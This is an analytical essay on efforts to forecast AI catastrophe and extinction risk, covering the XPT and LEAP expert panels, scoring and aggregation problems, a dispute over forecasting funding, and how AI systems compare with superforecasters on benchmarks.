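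Forecasters can base a probability on past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Even an event that seems unique may belong to one. Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, but they think AI extinction is much further from anything on record. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

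Forecasts can also rest on a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity hit Earth, but scientists can estimate the risk because thousands of small impacts show how quickly frequency falls with size. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than the science behind asteroid forecasts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

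The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a brilliant record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. They call the XPT the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but they found ordinary speculation in the participants' reasoning, such as the suggestion that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. A year later, FRI reported that short-run accuracy did not predict long-run views, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records.

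Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers are as good a way to communicate risk as FRI believes. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist at roughly a thousandth of that. Numbers add nothing if experts use them to express vague fears and officials interpret them just as vaguely.

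Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work at FRI, replied with much the same argument FRI makes for using numbers instead of vague words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman reasonably asks by how much. A claim that a policy makes things worse needs less evidence than an exact probability, but it does need some. One of the essay's readers complained that the uncertainty should apply to both sides of the argument.

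Hickman also points out that governments have to think about nuclear escalation, which has no clear reference class either. Her example of forecasting at its best is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus crowd put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing articles saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The episode shows that probabilities can be useful when commentators contradict each other. But the question resolved within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this kind of geopolitical forecasting.

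She is less convincing on track records. She argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. The XPT's superforecasters fit that description, and the argument is a reason to doubt their timelines. It gives less reason to doubt their extinction forecasts, because someone can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone.

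The two sides disagree less about the purpose of forecasting than their titles suggest. Hickman thinks the exact probability of doom matters less than finding the events that would come before a catastrophe and asking officials how much risk they will accept. She asks, for example, how estimates would change if China seized control of Taiwan's chip factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the questions measure something important. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, for which the forecast stood at 96%. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question was really about exam results. Narayanan later co-authored the LEAP paper, whose questions are mostly about abilities and effects of this kind.

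They still disagree about whether a probability of extinction should drive policy. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only reasons forecasters might set it too high, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must prove that the restriction is justified. That is a defensible rule for governments but a poor way to estimate a risk, since people who look for errors in only one direction will find errors in that direction.

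Another reader raised a difficulty that neither side resolves: when a forecaster says 3%, it isn't obvious how much safety work they are already assuming. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, so officials can see from it what would happen if they did nothing. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk, and the companies that build AI also work to make it reliable and controllable so that customers will buy it.

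### How little a century without disaster would reveal

Scoring can't settle the dispute between the XPT's experts and superforecasters within any useful period. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' median forecast of a 3% chance of extinction from AI will earn a Brier score of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% will earn about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'.

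The logarithmic rule hardly helps. The experts gave survival a probability of 97% and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival favours the superforecasters by a ratio of 1.027. Ratios from independent events multiply, so it would take about 112 separate survivals, each with the same pair of forecasts, to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour the experts by about 8 to 1 and cancel out about 78 of those survivals.

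Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%, and so overstates any smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions before the more accurate one was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. The exaggeration affects only one question in a hundred, so chance differences in the scores on the other questions can easily outweigh it.

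Those figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, as the XPT's participants did, their luck on most questions would be identical and would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. That is still far more than anyone will ever answer, so the conclusion holds. By the same arithmetic, asking mainly about unlikely events, where the two camps' forecasts differ by large factors, would partly solve the problem. A few hundred such questions about AI could show who exaggerates small risks in general, though not who is right about extinction.

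Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upward. They argue that because the logarithmic rule penalizes a mistaken 0% without limit, an unsure forecaster has reason to stay near the top of her range. But this doesn't seem to show that the rule inflates estimates. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, her probability is about 1%, and a proper rule gives her the best expected score for reporting that. Their objection to reciprocal scoring is stronger. Now that FRI has published the XPT's medians, participants who are paid to predict one another's forecasts in a future tournament can start from those figures and barely adjust them.

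### Wording, spread and statistics

FRI's own surveys show how much an answer can depend on the form of the question. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. The median was 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times lower, when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the odds and how much from the examples, and there is no good reason to treat either answer as what the public really thinks. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so their answers would probably change less. Still, the result is a good reason to ignore any poll in which ordinary people give the probability of extinction as a percentage.

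A median doesn't show how widely even the specialists disagreed. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. That range matters for policy, because at 12% AI would be among the most urgent problems any government faces, while at 0.25% it could be competing with several others. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. That spread matters less, because a government would respond the same way to a risk of one in a billion as to one in a trillion.

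Two reviewers raised further problems in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), written for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The Unjournal also had the AI model Claude compare the reviews with the published paper. The resulting *Deep Analysis* lists concerns about dropout, statistical inference, dependence between forecasts, and how FRI combined the forecasts. An AI-written list is weak evidence of exactly what the reviewers said, but all four problems are real.

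Because dropout was uneven, the final medians describe only the participants who stayed. Participants also worked in teams and read each other's arguments, so the 89 superforecasters' forecasts were not independent, and the results look more certain than they are. For example, if the errors of every pair of forecasters had a correlation of 0.3, averaging all 89 forecasts would remove only as much noise as averaging about three independent ones.

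How forecasts are combined can matter even more than who makes them. If nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 30%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 3.1%, which is 31 times higher. The median protects against one careless or eccentric answer, but the mean is the right figure for an official who thinks all ten forecasters are equally likely to be correct.

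## Have the forecasts helped anyone make decisions about AI?

FRI's main product for decision-makers is now LEAP, which it launched in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. Roughly once a month, it sends questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are a broader group than the XPT's, and at launch included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. FRI also runs studies on single topics, such as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, on which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) worked with academic economists.

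### What the panel expects

LEAP's ninth round, on risk, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, as defined in the XPT, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians.

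| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The XPT's AI specialists put the chance by 2100 at 12% without assuming anything about the speed of progress. LEAP's median expert gave a lower figure, even when assuming rapid progress and after four years in which AI had exceeded most forecasts. This is most likely because LEAP's panel is broader, which supports the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts.

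Some of the 8-point gap between the two worlds probably comes from the speed of AI progress, since optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But an official can't treat the whole gap as the benefit of slowing AI down. Rapid progress might come with fierce competition between companies or countries, which is dangerous in itself and might continue even if a law slowed AI.

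Some of the nearer-term forecasts look more useful to a government agency. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

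The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count under LEAP's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

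The rule is reasonable, because anyone can check whether an order came before or after a release. But a company planning for government intervention would care about the June order regardless of when it came. The panellists' explanations were more useful than the probability. Some who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. The June order fits that argument well.

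### A question that panellists may have misread

LEAP's first report misdescribed one of its most prominent results. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of that year, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and FRI reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

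A panellist's best answer to FRI's question can differ a lot from how likely she thinks rapid progress is. Suppose she thinks it is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%.

A blogger who writes as titotal raised the problem with FRI, which had corrected its report and public summary by early December. The correction couldn't fix the data. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and FRI's own researchers had mixed up the two meanings, so nobody knows which question most panellists were answering. FRI used the odd format because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, while a vote of the panel gives a definite result to score. Titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability, which would have taken little extra effort.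 The error affected one question out of 18.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. This might have pushed people's answers upward. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Events have since weakened the complaint, because AI systems in the slow scenario rarely find novel solutions to difficult problems, while real systems had helped to settle two Millennium Prize Problems by late 2026.

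### Which questions are worth asking

FRI has studied value of information to try to choose better questions. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will report a certain alarming finding. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 5%. The expected size of the change is therefore 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

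McCaslin and colleagues used a more complex measure that also works for people whose initial estimates are very low. They calculated how much an answer should improve the forecaster's logarithmic score on the main question, as a percentage of the improvement from learning the outcome. By that measure, the finding in the example would resolve about 14% of her uncertainty.

To find such questions about the risk of human extinction from AI, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly raise their estimate of the risk, usually for three successive dates. FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all skeptical that AI would cause extinction, spent about a minute judging each question and then around 20 minutes on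 each of a short list. Most also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold for comparison.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. The most informative was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Knowing the answer would resolve 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The most informative question for any date, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and a weak response to them, would resolve 6.3%, compared with 0.00% for a popular question about language models and chess.

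The interviews produced better questions, but "nine times as informative" mostly means nine times a very small number. The popular questions were also fairly easy to beat, because their writers weren't trying to predict extinction. With only seven or eight raters, one person's strong opinion could push a question to the top, as happened with the question about basic freedoms.

Whether an answer matters to a government also depends on the level of risk at which the government would act. In the earlier example, the forecaster's estimate starts at 10% and ends up at either 5% or 30%. A government that would pay for a safety measure at any risk above 3% would pay in both cases, so the answer is of no use to it. If the government would pay only above 20%, there is a one-in-five chance that the answer changes its decision. FRI's measure leaves out that threshold, but McCaslin and colleagues describe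 a later stage in which researchers take forecasts to policymakers and ask what would make the forecasts more relevant.

### The dispute over funding

In spring 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimates that funders connected to effective altruism have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on FRI. He compares forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose fans look for problems it might solve. He says other causes have produced concrete results, such as getting hens out of cages or the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, but he could find no case in which forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions about something that matters.

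Abramovitch's figures are rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions he attributed to it, and he agreed to correct the post. The Open Philanthropy grants to FRI described earlier total about $17.7 million, which is less than "tens of millions" suggests. The spending is still substantial. According to one commenter, Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. The fund had closed by the time the post appeared, but Abramovitch expected Coefficient Giving to keep granting at least $5 million a year for forecasting.

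Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied under the post that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions but that he couldn't share most of the details. The table lists his main examples.

| Who used FRI's work | What is public | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, in its call for better AI benchmarks | The call cites the XPT, and FRI was told that the XPT played a role | Yes, in part |
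| Coefficient Giving, in making other grants | FRI did research on commission | Not stated |
| AI companies, in their rules for developing more capable models | Only Rosenberg's account | He believes so, but outsiders can't check |
| Senior US national security officials | Only Rosenberg's account of their interest and FRI's advice | Not stated |
| The US Congressional Budget Office and agencies working on AI in the US and UK | FRI gave presentations and stays in contact | Not stated |
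| The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND | They cite FRI's research | Not stated |

Only the first example is both public and about a particular decision. XPT participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and FRI had found that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain disagreements about AI's impact. Both were good reasons to fund new benchmarks. However, Coefficient Giving is also FRI's main funder, so the example doesn't show that a government or company with no stake in forecasting would act on forecasts.

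The citations show that people who write for policymakers find the numbers worth quoting. That isn't evidence that the numbers changed any policymaker's decision, because a minister can quote a forecast that supports a policy she had already chosen.

The confidential work is hard to judge. Secrecy is normal for advice to security officials and companies, and FRI says it has shared details with its funders. One commenter had the impression that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning. That would be better evidence of influence on decisions than a citation, since companies rarely pay for advice they intend to ignore. Critics replied that the companies' safety policies are weak, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them weaker. Rosenberg answered that this work mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which experts and superforecasters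 have so far largely agreed.

Rosenberg conceded that forecasting's impact "has been far from the dream" he had long had for it, and that he was underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress. He thinks FRI is better compared with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it also means that nobody can easily tell whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

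A randomised trial could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would give forecasts to some decision-makers but not others, then compare what the two groups did. One commenter, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, was planning a trial of this kind.

Others thought donors had funded the wrong kind of forecasting. On the LessWrong copy of the post, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might overtake humans within a few years, agreed that pooled probabilities had a poor record so far. He was more excited about deep analysis that introduces new ways of thinking. *AI 2027* attracted far more public attention than most forecasts do, but Abramovitch expects its aggressive predictions to fail and make people who worry about AI look silly.

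### Why organisations ignore forecasts

The Swift Centre's executive director, a former adviser at the British Treasury, thinks forecasters misunderstand how governments work. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so a precise answer to someone else's question is of little use to them. If a paper for a minister includes a percentage, the minister may never see it, because the officials who check the paper will send it back as too technical. He has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. When he asks policy officials about large forecasting reports, most laugh and say they don't have time.

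He still thinks numbers are valuable, but mainly inside the meeting. If two advisers who both said "likely" turn out to be 40 percentage points apart, they have found something to discuss. Small gains in accuracy matter much less to him. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, likewise knew of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%. When he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed saw accurate forecasts as a side effect. They thought it was more useful to have to state questions clearly and bring disagreements into the open.

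The director of the Swift Centre, which sells this kind of help, complains that donors preferred to fund research and platforms over training for officials. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account fits the few publicly known cases of forecasts changing decisions. It also suggests that more accurate forecasts alone won't change more decisions. Conditional trees come closer to addressing his complaint because they help people work out what to watch for, but FRI tested them on a question about extinction by 2100 rather than a problem that an official had brought to it.

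### Forecasts from AI systems

AI could make forecasts far cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer almost any question at once. Rosenberg expects the cost to fall more than a hundredfold. He also expects officials to be able to give AI forecasters confidential documents, which FRI has heard is especially important to officials.

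The best AI systems now roughly match skilled humans on standard forecasting questions. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about unusual events.

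The comparison is indirect, because FRI last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical adjustments to compare answers to different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to look for flaws, but some of the flaws it found are real. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a LEAP panellist who warned that if FRI tests enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the platform questions are about football goals or temperature records, not the problems clients bring to forecasters.

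AI systems may also be relying on other people's forecasts. Many of ForecastBench's questions come with a market price, and *The copier line*, an analysis of the results, found that none of 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown. A system can score well by repeating a good market price, but that won't help an official whose question has no market.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions, which avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, in which ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville,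 a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

Both people and AI systems are still weak at forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

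Nobody yet knows how good AI systems are at the conditional forecasts that officials need most. When FRI tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI's researchers told Alexander they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They are working on a new benchmark to measure the gap.

Nobody can check forecasts of what a real-world policy would cause, so FRI is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, then compare the results with the AI's predictions. The test would show whether AI can distinguish the effects of a decision from things that merely tend to accompany it, though success in a game wouldn't prove that AI can forecast the effects of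 a real law.
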